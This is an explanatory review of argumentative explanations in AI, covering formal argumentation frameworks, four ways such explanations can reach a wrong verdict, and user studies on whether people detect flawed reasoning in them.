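# User studies on whether people detect flawed reasoning in argumentative explanations

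## What is an argumentative explanation, and how can it go wrong?

An argumentative explanation sets out the arguments for and against a decision and how they affect one another. A bank might use one to explain why it refused a loan, or a hospital to explain why its software recommends one drug over another. An ordinary explanation usually gives only the reasons for the decision, while an argumentative explanation also gives the reasons against it and shows which arguments outweighed them.

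Argumentative explanations come from computational argumentation. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes this field as a branch of artificial intelligence that represents information as arguments and the relations between them. Programs built on it can present an explanation as a tree that follows a dispute move by move, a set of arguments that together defend a conclusion, or a score for how much each argument contributed.

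Researchers value these explanations partly because they expect a person who can see every argument and objection to be able to spot a mistake and challenge the decision. Only experiments can settle whether people can do this. Mistakes also come in several kinds, which take different work to spot. To illustrate them, suppose a care assistant, human or automated, looks after an elderly man and must decide whether to tell his daughter that he missed his heart medicine. Argument A is that the assistant should tell her, to protect his safety. Argument B is that the assistant should not tell her, to protect his privacy.

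### Arguments, attacks and acceptance

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the usual formal starting point, the argumentation framework. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack, or count against, which others. The framework does not represent what the arguments are about, so it can be drawn as a diagram with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks.

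*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) restates Dung's account of which arguments a reasonable person can accept together. A set of arguments S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. S is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another member. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, and it is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it. Informally, a preferred extension is a position that someone can hold without contradiction and defend against every objection in the framework, but cannot enlarge without losing one of those properties.

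If the attacks never run in a circle, there is exactly one such position, and a reader can find it by hand. The reader accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. Any argument whose attackers have all been rejected is then accepted too, and the process repeats until every argument is accepted or rejected. Suppose that C attacks B and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and B is rejected. B was A's only attacker, so A is accepted as well. This is called reinstatement, where a defeated argument becomes accepted again because another argument defeats its attacker. Reinstatement matters for explanations because a verdict (the decision that the explanation is meant to justify) often rests on an argument that looks defeated until the reader checks what attacks its attacker.

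In the medicine case, A and B attack each other, since the assistant cannot both tell the daughter and keep quiet. The pencil method cannot start, because every argument has an attacker. There are two preferred extensions, one containing only A and the other only B. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, call this kind of situation a dilemma. A cautious reading of Dung's model accepts neither argument and a permissive reading allows either, but neither reading gives a reason to choose one over the other.

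### Values

Bench-Capon's remedy was to record why each argument matters. The first version appeared in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), and the 2003 paper developed it. A value-based framework has five parts: the arguments, the attacks, a set of values, a function *val* that assigns to each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An attack now succeeds or fails depending on the audience. For an audience p,

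a defeats b if and only if a attacks b and p does not rank val(b) above val(a).

An attack therefore fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds. Removing the failed attacks leaves an ordinary Dung framework. *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses this definition unchanged as the baseline for its own model.

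A value priority is a ranking of values that determines which attacks succeed. If the care assistant ranks safety above privacy, B's attack on A fails and A's attack on B succeeds. Only A is accepted, so the verdict is to tell the daughter.

Factual arguments need separate treatment because they promote no value in the ordinary sense. Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a value and requires every audience to rank it first. He reasons that people may choose between life and property, but that ranking any value above the facts is wishful thinking. A factual argument therefore defeats any argument it attacks, however much the audience cares about the value that argument promotes. This rule is sensible for true statements, but it applies equally to a false statement that somebody has entered as a fact.

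### Supports and starting scores

Many recent systems use numbers in place of a ranking. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes programs in which a language model turns text into arguments and a separate solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, computes the result. The programs use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which has arguments and attacks as before, plus a relation of support (one argument counts in favour of another) and a starting score between 0 and 1 for each argument. Each argument ends with a final strength rather than simply being accepted or rejected. This strength depends on the argument's starting score and on the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

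A common rule for computing that strength, DF-QuAD, combines the final strengths of an argument's attackers, s₁, s₂, and so on, into a single number, *att* = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and combines the strengths of its supporters into *sup* in the same way. If the argument's starting score is *b*, its final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*sup* − *att*) when *sup* is at least as large as *att*, and *b* − *b*(*att* − *sup*) otherwise.

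In the medicine case, suppose the claim "tell the daughter" starts at a neutral score of 0.5. A supports it with a score of 0.8 and B attacks it with a score of 0.6 (the scores are invented for illustration). The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the verdict is again to tell her. The gap between 0.8 and 0.6 now represents the priority of safety over privacy, but readers have to work that out themselves.

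### Four routes to the wrong verdict

Suppose "tell her" is the right verdict. At least four different flaws would make the explanation support "do not tell" instead. The table shows the outcome of each flaw under both calculations. Factual arguments have a score of 1, so they completely cancel any argument they attack. In the weighted version, reversing the priority swaps the scores of A and B.

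| Version | Arguments shown | Value priority | Accepted arguments | Strength of "tell her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A, B | safety above privacy | A | 0.60 |
| False premise | A, B, "the tablet was only a vitamin" | safety above privacy | B and the vitamin argument | 0.20 |
| Wrong attack | A, B, "he took yesterday's dose" | safety above privacy | B and the argument about yesterday | 0.20 |
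| Reversed priority | A, B | privacy above safety | B | 0.40 |
| Omission | B | safety above privacy | B | 0.20 |

The first flaw is a false premise. Someone has added the argument that the missed tablet was only a vitamin, with an arrow to A. This argument is a factual claim and nothing attacks it, so it defeats A. B had no other attacker, so it is reinstated. The reasoning itself is fine, because if the tablet had been a vitamin, the safety case for telling the daughter would have been weak. A reader can find the flaw only by checking the packet or the prescription record, not by rereading the explanation, and needs some reason to check.

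A reader who does check the record can argue that it lists the missed tablet as heart medicine. That argument defeats the vitamin argument and reinstates A. But if the other side maintains its claim, and the two factual claims attack each other, the framework again has two preferred extensions, one for each version of the facts. Bench-Capon found the same deadlock in an example about a supply of insulin, and concluded that the parties have to settle the facts before they try to persuade each other about values.

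A wrong attack is an attack shown in the explanation although the first argument gives no good reason against the second. Here the added argument is that the father took yesterday's dose. This is true, so checking the facts will not reveal the error. Readers have to judge for themselves that yesterday's dose does not make today's missed dose any safer. Bench-Capon treats a practical argument as the claim that some action, in some circumstances, would promote some good. An opponent can deny the circumstances, deny that the action would promote the good, propose another action that promotes it too, deny that the good is worth promoting, or point to a more important good. The remark about yesterday does none of these. The reader can keep the argument and remove only the attack arrow, after which A stands again, whereas a false premise would require rejecting the argument itself.

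The two flawed explanations have the same diagram, in which A and B attack each other and an unattacked fact attacks A. So does a good explanation in which the fact is that the father's doctor told him to skip today's dose. No solver can tell the three apart, because they differ only in what the words mean and whether they are true. Bench-Capon acknowledges that his model assumes the parties already agree on which arguments exist and which attack which. A reader who looks for false premises and wrong attacks is questioning what the model takes as given.

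Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it stands under every ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it stands under only some. In the sound version of the medicine case, both A and B are subjectively acceptable. Adding either of the bad factual arguments makes B objectively acceptable, because B then stands whichever value comes first. A reader who checks whether the assistant ranks safety high enough will find nothing wrong with the ranking, and will find that changing it makes no difference. Objective acceptability holds only for the arguments and arrows that somebody chose to draw, so it is not the guarantee its name suggests.

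When the value priority is reversed, the assistant puts privacy above safety, so A's attack on B fails and B's attack on A succeeds. Every arrow is correct and there is no fact to look up, so the reader has to find the ranking and compare it with their own values. A mismatch is less clearly an error than the flaws in the other cases. In Bench-Capon's account, people choose their rankings, and a reasonable person might well put a competent adult's privacy first. The priority is wrong only by some standard, such as the father's wishes, the care service's policy or the reader's convictions.

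People's priorities can also change with context. Sadowski and Chudziak give the example of an argument from safety that beats an argument from cost during an incident, but not when the same people are doing routine planning. They also generated small random frameworks, each with a record of which attacks succeed in which context, and tested whether they could reproduce that record by giving each argument one value and ranking the values separately for each context. This worked for about 55 percent of frameworks with three arguments and one context, but for fewer than one in ten thousand with five arguments and two contexts. Sadowski and Chudziak stress that random frameworks are not real disputes, so we can infer little about care homes from these figures. But the results do suggest that "safety above privacy" leaves out much of what someone may believe about when safety should win, and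 a reader who agrees with the slogan may still disagree with its use in the case at hand.

The last flaw is omission, which leaves out a premise, step or argument the verdict needs. If the explanation omits A, B has no attackers and is accepted. Everything that remains can be true, relevant and in line with the reader's values. In practice, the reader can catch the flaw only by thinking of A unaided.

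Bench-Capon's 2002 paper shows that leaving out one argument can change the conclusion. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. Bench-Capon sets out six arguments about whether this was justified, one of which is that Hal has endangered Carla's life. For an audience that ranks life above property, the six together imply that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. Without the argument about the danger to Carla, the same audience must conclude that he may take it without compensating her, even though its ranking and the attacks among the other five arguments are unchanged. Bench-Capon had a legitimate reason to remove the argument, because he was considering a variant in which Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself. But someone who saw only the five arguments, and was not told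 that Carla is diabetic, would have little evidence that one was missing.

Checklists could make it easier to notice what an argument leaves out. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that anyone can ask about an argument for an action. Some are close to the checks above, such as whether the supposed circumstances are true or whether the value is legitimate. Another is whether the action has a side effect that harms some other value. Asking this about "do not tell" immediately brings up the father's safety. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon designed the questions to generate attacks, and someone still has to ask them.

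An explanation can also fail in a way the four errors don't cover, by misrepresenting how the system reached its decision. Leofante and colleagues use the term faithfulness for accuracy in this respect. An unfaithful explanation may contain flawless arguments, in which case readers could not detect the problem by examining them, however carefully. The four errors are flaws in the case for the verdict, so an attentive reader could in principle find them.

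### The claim under test

Contestability means that a person can challenge a decision and, if the challenge is right, change it. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In a position paper, Leofante and colleagues say that honouring such a right requires four things: explanations from the system, grounds for the objection from the person contesting, a way for the two to interact, and the system's ability to redress whatever the objection gets right. They argue that computational argumentation is "ideally suited" to provide all four.

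A person can contest an outcome, such as a refused loan, without an explanation. To contest the reasoning behind it, or the model as a whole, they need to see how the model works, and the paper calls explanations "windows" without which this kind of contestation cannot happen. In its example, a lender grants loans only to people with continuous employment, and counts employment as continuous only if there were no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave and learns only that "career breaks" weighed against them has a weak case. If the explanation sets out the rules themselves, the applicant can object that the definition of continuous employment is biased against parents, and the lender can add an exception.

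Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, report the view that systems designed for contestability can enable users to detect and correct errors. They distinguish explaining how a decision came about from justifying it, which requires showing that the decision is acceptable under the relevant laws and norms. Their grounds for contesting a decision overlap with the four errors and include appeals to values, factual mistakes ("You claimed that I am not employed, but here is my employment record") and norms that the institution chose or applied wrongly. Vasileiou and colleagues define the systems they hope for by their openness to inspection and revision. In their medical example, a program recommends a drug because the symptoms fit a condition that the drug treats well. A physician adds the argument that the patient has a contraindication, and the solver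 recomputes the verdict, which may flip.

The proponents do not claim to have shown that readers find mistakes. Leofante and colleagues leave the evidence for their position to future work. They cite a user study, but it concerns whether contestability changes how fair people think a system is. Vasileiou and colleagues list "how easily can humans locate and correct mistakes" among the open questions.

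The worked examples cannot answer this question because the people in them already know the objection. The applicant knows about the parental leave and the physician knows about the contraindication, so the explanation only has to show them where the objection fits. Someone who reads that the father's tablet was only a vitamin, and that his privacy therefore prevails, can see the whole structure of the argument but may still agree with it without noticing the flaw.

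## What counts as catching an error, and which studies have measured it?

Suppose a hundred people read the explanation that calls the father's tablet "only a vitamin", and forty of them say they don't trust it. Some of the forty may have missed the error and answered that way because they distrust any software that gives medical advice, or because they think a daughter should always know. An experiment on detection therefore needs planted errors, which are flaws the experimenters put into explanations on purpose, and clean explanations, which contain no planted error. It also needs a response that people would rarely give unless they had noticed the flaw.

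### Planted errors and clean explanations

Experimenters who plant errors know in advance what readers should find. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied arguments without planted errors. Two of them independently read real safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is safe to operate, and noted each piece of faulty reasoning and what was wrong with it. In nine pages of diagrams about letting aircraft fly closer together vertically, one reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four of these were the same. Part of the difference came from how they counted, since one weak step recurred many times and only one reviewer flagged every instance. In the safety case for a radioactive waste store, one reviewer flagged three fallacies and the other none, and the two later agreed that one of the three was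 sound reasoning. They settled on a joint list for each document, which would still omit any fallacy they both missed.

A clean explanation should match the flawed one in everything except the flaw. In the medicine case, the wrong attack is the remark about yesterday's dose, and the clean version says instead that the father's doctor told him to skip today's dose. The two versions have the same diagram and verdict and are about the same length, so people who flag only the remark about yesterday's dose are probably responding to its meaning. Different people should read the two versions, because anyone who saw them side by side would know where to look.

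Experimenters also have to check that readers see the intended argument. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), participants judged how the statements in a dialogue related to one another, and relatively few consistently identified the attacks the researchers intended. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* describes a similar problem with ordinary prose. Participants who diagrammed the same article produced very different structures. If readers mistake an attack for a change of subject, their failure to flag it is weak evidence of whether they can judge attacks.

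### Responses that show detection

Lower trust is the weakest sign of detection, because people can lose trust in an explanation for other reasons, such as its tone or source. Disagreement with the verdict is a slightly better sign, but it also depends on the reader's values. A reader who believes that daughters should always know will reject "do not tell" even without noticing that the vitamin claim is false, while one who puts privacy first may notice and still accept the verdict.

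Flagging is stronger evidence because the reader answers a direct question about whether the explanation contains an error, but someone who tossed a coin would still flag about half of the flawed explanations. Locating the error is harder to do by luck, since a random guess among ten premises and attacks would succeed only one time in ten. If the error is an omission, the reader can't point to it and has to name what is missing.

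The best evidence that a reader has caught a flaw is a correct account of why it is a flaw. Someone might point to the remark about yesterday's dose and object that the father never took it. That reader has found the flawed remark but misidentified the problem, because the remark is true but irrelevant. The difference matters for contestability, since a care service that checked the objection would find it mistaken and could leave the decision unchanged. Measuring this response takes a lot of work, because somebody has to grade the written answers, preferably without knowing which explanations were flawed.

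In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019), 61 students ticked "accept", "undecided" or "reject" for each argument in sets about which islanders to trust. Their answers show whether people can work out what a set of attacks implies, which is a different skill from noticing that one of the attacks is unjustified.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and d-prime

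The detection rate is the share of flawed explanations that participants flag as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean explanations that they flag as flawed. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since someone who flags everything has a detection rate of 100 percent. D-prime combines the two rates to measure how well people separate flawed from clean explanations, whatever their general readiness to flag:

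d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a share and gives the point that has that share of the area under the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84.

The formula assumes that each explanation gives the reader some sense that something is wrong. The strength of this sense follows one bell curve for clean explanations and another, equally wide, for flawed ones. The reader flags an explanation whenever the sense passes a threshold. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d-prime of 0, people flag flawed and clean explanations equally often.

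Response bias is a person's general readiness or reluctance to flag, which in this model depends on where the threshold lies. A common measure is

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

This value is 0 when the threshold is halfway between the two centres, negative for people who flag readily, and positive for people who flag reluctantly.

Two invented groups show why the detection rate misleads by itself.

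| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% |
| d-prime | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.55 |

Group B is much worse than group A at telling flawed explanations from clean ones, and catches 80 percent of the flawed ones largely because it flags most of what it reads. An experimenter who used only flawed explanations would miss this difference and rate the groups as equally good. The difference would matter in practice, where flawed explanations may be uncommon. If ten of 100 explanations were flawed, both groups would flag eight of the ten, but group A would also flag 18 clean explanations and group B would flag 54. Only about one in eight of group B's flags would be correct.

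The z-score is infinite for rates of 0 or 100 percent, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly before calculating d-prime. With few participants or explanations, d-prime also needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data.

### A detection test on formal argument graphs

One recent study combined planted errors, clean controls and formal argument structures, but it tested a language model rather than people. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, started with 112 short texts whose argument structure human annotators had mapped. They converted each map into a formal graph and made flawed copies with one defect each: a missing required field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a nonexistent item, or a circular chain of supporting arguments. The model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reviewed 404 flawed graphs and the 112 originals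 three times each.

For each type of defect, the model flagged 96 to 100 percent of the flawed graphs in at least one of its three attempts. It also flagged 11 of the 112 original graphs, a false-alarm rate of just under 10 percent. For the circular chains, 97 percent of which it caught, these rates imply a d-prime of about 3.2. False alarms were more common on graphs containing an exception, a premise that blocks an argument, and in some of these cases the model had treated the exception as support.

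The originals contained some flaws of their own, because Bąba and Chudziak had filled in some labels mechanically. Of the model's 261 raw objections, 218 concerned those labels and were largely correct. Bąba and Chudziak therefore counted only objections to the parts that the human annotators had supplied. An experiment with people would need the same care, because a participant who finds a real flaw in a supposedly flawless explanation has not raised a false alarm.

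The high scores are weak evidence of how well people would detect false premises, wrong attacks or questionable value priorities, because all the planted defects broke the form of the graph. An ordinary checking program finds every one in about a millisecond. The wrong attack in the medicine case, however, leaves the form intact.

A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that planted errors in formal argument structures and counted how many of them people caught, though one may well exist. The evidence on whether people catch errors comes mainly from ordinary written reasoning, including an 800-person study of flawed moral reasoning.

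Developers have also demonstrated corrections without testing whether anyone else would find the error. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a program that recommends medical treatments. Its developers inspected the program's arguments about a 60-gray course of radiotherapy. Two contained the correct objection that 40 gray usually suits elderly patients better, but four supporting arguments outweighed them. The developers changed some starting scores and clarified two descriptions to improve the recommendations.

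### Studies that asked for ratings

Most of the user studies asked participants to rate explanations for qualities such as clarity, plausibility or satisfaction. High ratings can't show that people would catch an error. Without a flawed and a clean version to compare, a high rating could mean either that the explanation was good or that readers missed its flaws. Even a lower rating for the flawed version would be only weak evidence that readers caught the error, for the same reasons that lower trust is.

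Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018), in *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, divided 60 university students into three groups of 20 and showed each group a mock-up of a camera recommendation website. One group read that the cameras were top-rated, and another read only positive reasons based on personal preferences and the choices of similar users. The third group read arguments for and against each camera, with ratings and reviews from photographers. The groups rated their explanations 2.87, 3.75 and 4.35 on average, respectively, on a five-point scale. Overall satisfaction was also higher with the arguments than with the simple version (4.15 against 3.30), but part of the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the argumentative form.

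The experiment contained no planted errors, but participants could have questioned one claim in the explanations. The mock-up had no working recommender and showed everyone the same five cameras, so a statement that the cameras had the features "you liked" couldn't have been based on the participant's own history. Naveed and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone noticed this, because they were studying how people receive different styles of explanation.

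Hernandez-Bocanegra, Donkers and Ziegler (2020), in *Effects of Argumentative Explanation Types on the Perception of Review-Based Recommendations*, analysed ratings from 152 online workers who had read about five recommended hotels. They randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of explanation, in a brief or a detailed version. One kind gave percentages of positive and negative comments, another summarised the comments in words, and the third quoted a helpful review. Participants rated the percentages higher in quality than the summaries (3.98 against 3.56 out of 5). The level of detail made no clear difference.

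Participants who saw percentages also agreed more strongly than those who saw a single review that the system explained its recommendations. But the kind of explanation did not significantly affect whether they said they understood why the system had recommended the hotels. If people can feel that they have received an explanation without feeling that they understand it, neither feeling is a safe guide to whether they would spot a mistake.

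Hernandez-Bocanegra and colleagues also planted no errors, but their templates included a stock reply to bad reviews, that complaints seemed to concern isolated incidents or guests with very high expectations. In formal terms, this reply attacks the complaints and reinstates the case for the hotel. The detailed version with percentages supported the reply with the claim that few guests had made similar complaints, but the brief version gave no such reason. A sceptical reader might have called the attack wrong, but participants were asked only to rate the explanations as a whole.

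Expert readers might be harder to satisfy. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) showed eight physicians from two hospitals ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then read three template-based arguments for the computer's diagnosis. One named two features that made the diagnosis likely, another described what would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons to rule out the alternatives.

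The physicians rated each argument from 1 to 5 for whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and for whether they would use a similar one with a colleague. The argument from two features scored highest for comprehensibility and plausibility. Completeness scores were lower, and most physicians would not have used any of the three types with a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were. They also disliked seeing the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous.

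Liedeker and colleagues do not describe planting any errors, and the physicians' reluctance does not show that they had found any. A plausibility rating can also miss whether an explanation is faithful to the system. For the argument from two features, the researchers used a program called LIME to estimate which features had most influenced the prediction. If medical experts did not consider the top features relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential features that the experts did consider relevant. The replacement would tend to make an explanation more plausible to a doctor but less faithful to the system, and the physicians had no way to tell.

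### Recall, changed opinions and agreement with wrong verdicts

Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), in *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation*, measured recall and changes of position as well as ratings. Their 25 postgraduate students each read one debate as plain text and then explored another as a graph of claims, premises, supports and attacks. Twenty-one liked the graph and nine liked the text. Participants found the graph less work but spent longer on it, with a median of about 13 minutes against 11 for the text. They recalled the claims about equally well in both formats. Ten changed their position after the text and 13 after the graph, and the size of the changes did not differ significantly. Everyone used the text first, so practice or tiredness could have affected any of these comparisons.

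Neither recall nor a change of opinion shows that someone found a flaw. People can remember a bad argument perfectly, and the study planted no error that a change of opinion could have corrected. Participants also ticked the critical questions (standard challenges to a type of argument) that they thought the graph had used. They ticked more when they knew less about the topic, which Mardah and colleagues took as a sign of more critical reading. But the researchers counted the ticks without checking whether they were right, so a participant who ticked every question would have appeared the most critical.

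Of these studies, *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a detection test, because it gave some participants deliberately wrong predictions. It recruited 80 people in Britain to discuss a computer's predictions about credit and diabetes with a chatbot. For some, the predictions came from a model trained on correct data, and for the others, from a model trained on the same data with every answer reversed. Each person had one conversation in which the chatbot could offer arguments about the subject and one in which it could not. The arguments came from trees of supporting and attacking arguments. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the predictions and how plausible they found them.

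Feustel and colleagues expected the arguments to help people recognize wrong predictions and so agree with them less. In the diabetes conversations, agreement with the wrong model was the same with and without arguments. In the credit conversations, people who had asked for arguments agreed with the wrong model more. The last column of the table is a rough counterpart to d-prime, because it shows how far the ratings separated right predictions from wrong ones.

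| Conversation | Agreement with correct model | Agreement with wrong model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, no arguments | 3.56 | 3.30 | 0.26 |
| Credit, with arguments | 3.67 | 4.15 | −0.48 |
| Diabetes, no arguments | 3.62 | 3.13 | 0.49 |
| Diabetes, with arguments | 4.19 | 3.12 | 1.07 |

Arguments went with better separation for diabetes and with the reverse of it for credit. I would not make much of either pattern.

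Each average comes from only 13 to 27 conversations, and the comparison was not fully randomized. Feustel and colleagues grouped the conversations by whether the person had asked for arguments, so the "no arguments" rows include 19 conversations in which participants could have asked for arguments but never did. Only the increase in agreement with the wrong credit model remained significant after they corrected for three comparisons, but they ran twelve such tests on agreement and plausibility.

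The planted flaw was also in the model's predictions, not in the arguments. Feustel and colleagues had edited the trees by hand, removing irrelevant arguments and correcting supports and attacks that the software had mislabelled. Most of the remaining arguments explained why a feature matters, for example why savings are relevant to a loan. Such arguments are equally true whether the prediction is right or wrong, so a participant could check every one, find nothing wrong, and still have no reason to doubt the prediction.

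## Do people notice when one argument wrongly defeats another?

To correct the wrong attack in the medicine case, a reader has to see that the remark about yesterday's dose doesn't answer the argument from safety. The reader also has to work out that, without the attack, the safety argument stands again and the verdict should be to tell the daughter. Someone who judges only the remark's relevance may dislike it but leave the verdict unchanged, while someone who is good only at working out consequences will reason correctly from a bad attack.

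Most experiments on formal argument structures test only how people judge the consequences of attacks between arguments. Researchers write everyday arguments whose attacks they consider sound, ask people which arguments they accept, and compare the answers with those of a formal theory.

### Does an argument recover when its attacker falls?

In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. One of their six sets of arguments began with the argument that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The second argument, the attacker, was that the battery is working because it was changed today. The third, the defender, countered the attacker with the argument that the battery wasn't changed because the garage was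 closed today. Participants rated their confidence that the car would halt from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after reading the first argument alone, then with the attacker, and then with all three arguments.

Across the six sets, average confidence in the original argument was 5.9 when it appeared alone, 4.0 with the attacker, and 5.2 with both the attacker and the defender. All three differences were statistically significant. People therefore reinstated the original argument, but the defender restored only 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost to the attacker. In Dung's theory, the original argument is accepted equally whether it appears alone or is defended against an attacker.

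A further experiment with 47 people compared this pattern with a harder one, in which two defenders contradict each other. For example, the argument that Cody flies because he is a bird meets two replies, one that he is a rabbit and the other that he is a cat. He can't be both, but either way he isn't a bird. The contradictory pair restored confidence about as well as a single defender did, and again only partly.

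Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one objection may prompt people to think of other, unanswered objections. If so, a wrong attack could lower confidence in an argument even among readers who reject the attack. Someone who dismisses the remark about yesterday's dose might still end up less sure of the safety argument than if they had never read the remark. However, the experiments measured recovery after a counterargument, not after readers had rejected an attack on their own.

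In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021) repeated the first experiment online. Among the 103 people who finished, average confidence was 5.61 for the original argument alone and 5.21 after they saw the defender. Another 96 people saw all three arguments at once, so no new objection could surprise them, and their average of 5.12 did not differ significantly from 5.21. A third group of 110 first read general rules, for example that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. They gave higher ratings throughout, but their confidence fell by a similar amount between the two stages. The incomplete recovery therefore seems to be real, but its cause is still unclear.

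None of these experiments deliberately included a wrong attack. Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people to check that the defenders worked, and confidence in the attackers' conclusions fell from 5.1 to 4.1. But 4 is the middle of the scale, so on average the defenders left people unsure about the attackers rather than convinced that they were wrong. In the car example, Alex could have changed the battery at home, so a participant who thought of that might reasonably doubt the defender. They would have found a real weakness in it, but their low rating would look like a failure to reinstate the original argument.

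### What people bring from outside the text

Background knowledge visibly affected people's answers in an experiment reported in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, 2014). Each of 161 online workers read one of eight short texts about two people who disagreed, then said which speaker was right or that they could not tell.

Four basic texts gave a reason to prefer the second speaker, so that speaker was right under the formal theory. Four extended texts added an argument that cancelled that reason, so the theory's answer was "cannot tell". In the text about politics, for instance, a politician says that a region's citizens will be poorer if it becomes independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they won't. In the extended version, the moderator says that more recent research disputes the document.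 The table shows how many participants gave the theory's answer.

| Topic | Basic text: "second speaker is right" | Extended text: "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

The theory's answer was the most popular one for seven of the eight texts. But judging by the percentages, only 88 of the 161 participants (55 percent) gave that answer, compared with the 33 percent or so expected from random choice among three options.

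Cerutti and colleagues then looked at where people had departed from the theory. The basic texts about the weather and the used car had the same formal structure, but 45 percent of people were undecided about the weather and 32 percent about the car. Most of those undecided about the car said they lacked information. Most of those undecided about the weather gave reasons specific to the subject, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." This is a reasonable objection that was missing from the text. People contesting a real decision ought to bring this kind of knowledge, but here it counted as a departure from the theory.

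The romance texts show the opposite problem. Participants rated how far they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy, and how relevant this was to their conclusion. The basic car and romance texts had the same structure, but the median rating on both questions was 6.5 out of 7 for the car text and 2 for the romance text. Yet 69 percent of the romance readers sided with the second speaker, so many of them must have reached the theory's answer without accepting the step that was supposed to lead to it.

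In the extended romance text, 48 percent sided with the first speaker. Cerutti and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the topic or to the added argument, which took a different form from those in the other texts. They made these comparisons after seeing the results, with only 16 to 25 people per text, so the details may be unreliable.

### Does showing a graph help?

An argumentative explanation often comes with a diagram, which might help people work out what follows from the attacks. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested this with 98 master's students in Belgrade. The students first took a short tutorial on arguments, attacks and graphs. They then completed 16 tasks, in each of which they rated the strength of two to four arguments from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).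 The researchers randomly assigned 57 students to see each text with its graph and the other 41 to see only the text.

The researchers checked the ratings against five principles from formal theories that score or rank arguments.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Void precedence: an argument that nothing attacks is stronger than one that something attacks | 47.3% | 73.0% |
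| Maximality: an argument that nothing attacks has the highest possible strength | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Independence: adding unconnected arguments does not change how the others rank | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within tasks: arguments in equivalent positions in a graph are equally strong | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Anonymity between tasks: two sets with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking, whatever they are about | 24.9% | 63.5% |

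The graph group did significantly better on all five, which is good evidence that graphs can help people with a little training follow a given structure. The result does not show whether graphs would also help people notice that the structure is wrong.

Independence comes closest to a test of relevance. In one task, two people disagree about whether Lady Gaga's dress was green or red. A later task adds that she was nominated for a neuroscience award, and that only scientists can be nominated. These additions are irrelevant to the colour of the dress, and most participants ranked the original two arguments as before. But the graph also showed no arrow between the award and the dress, so participants could see from the graph that the award was irrelevant. A wrong attack would appear in the graph as an arrow from an irrelevant argument, and would mislead a reader who trusted the graph.

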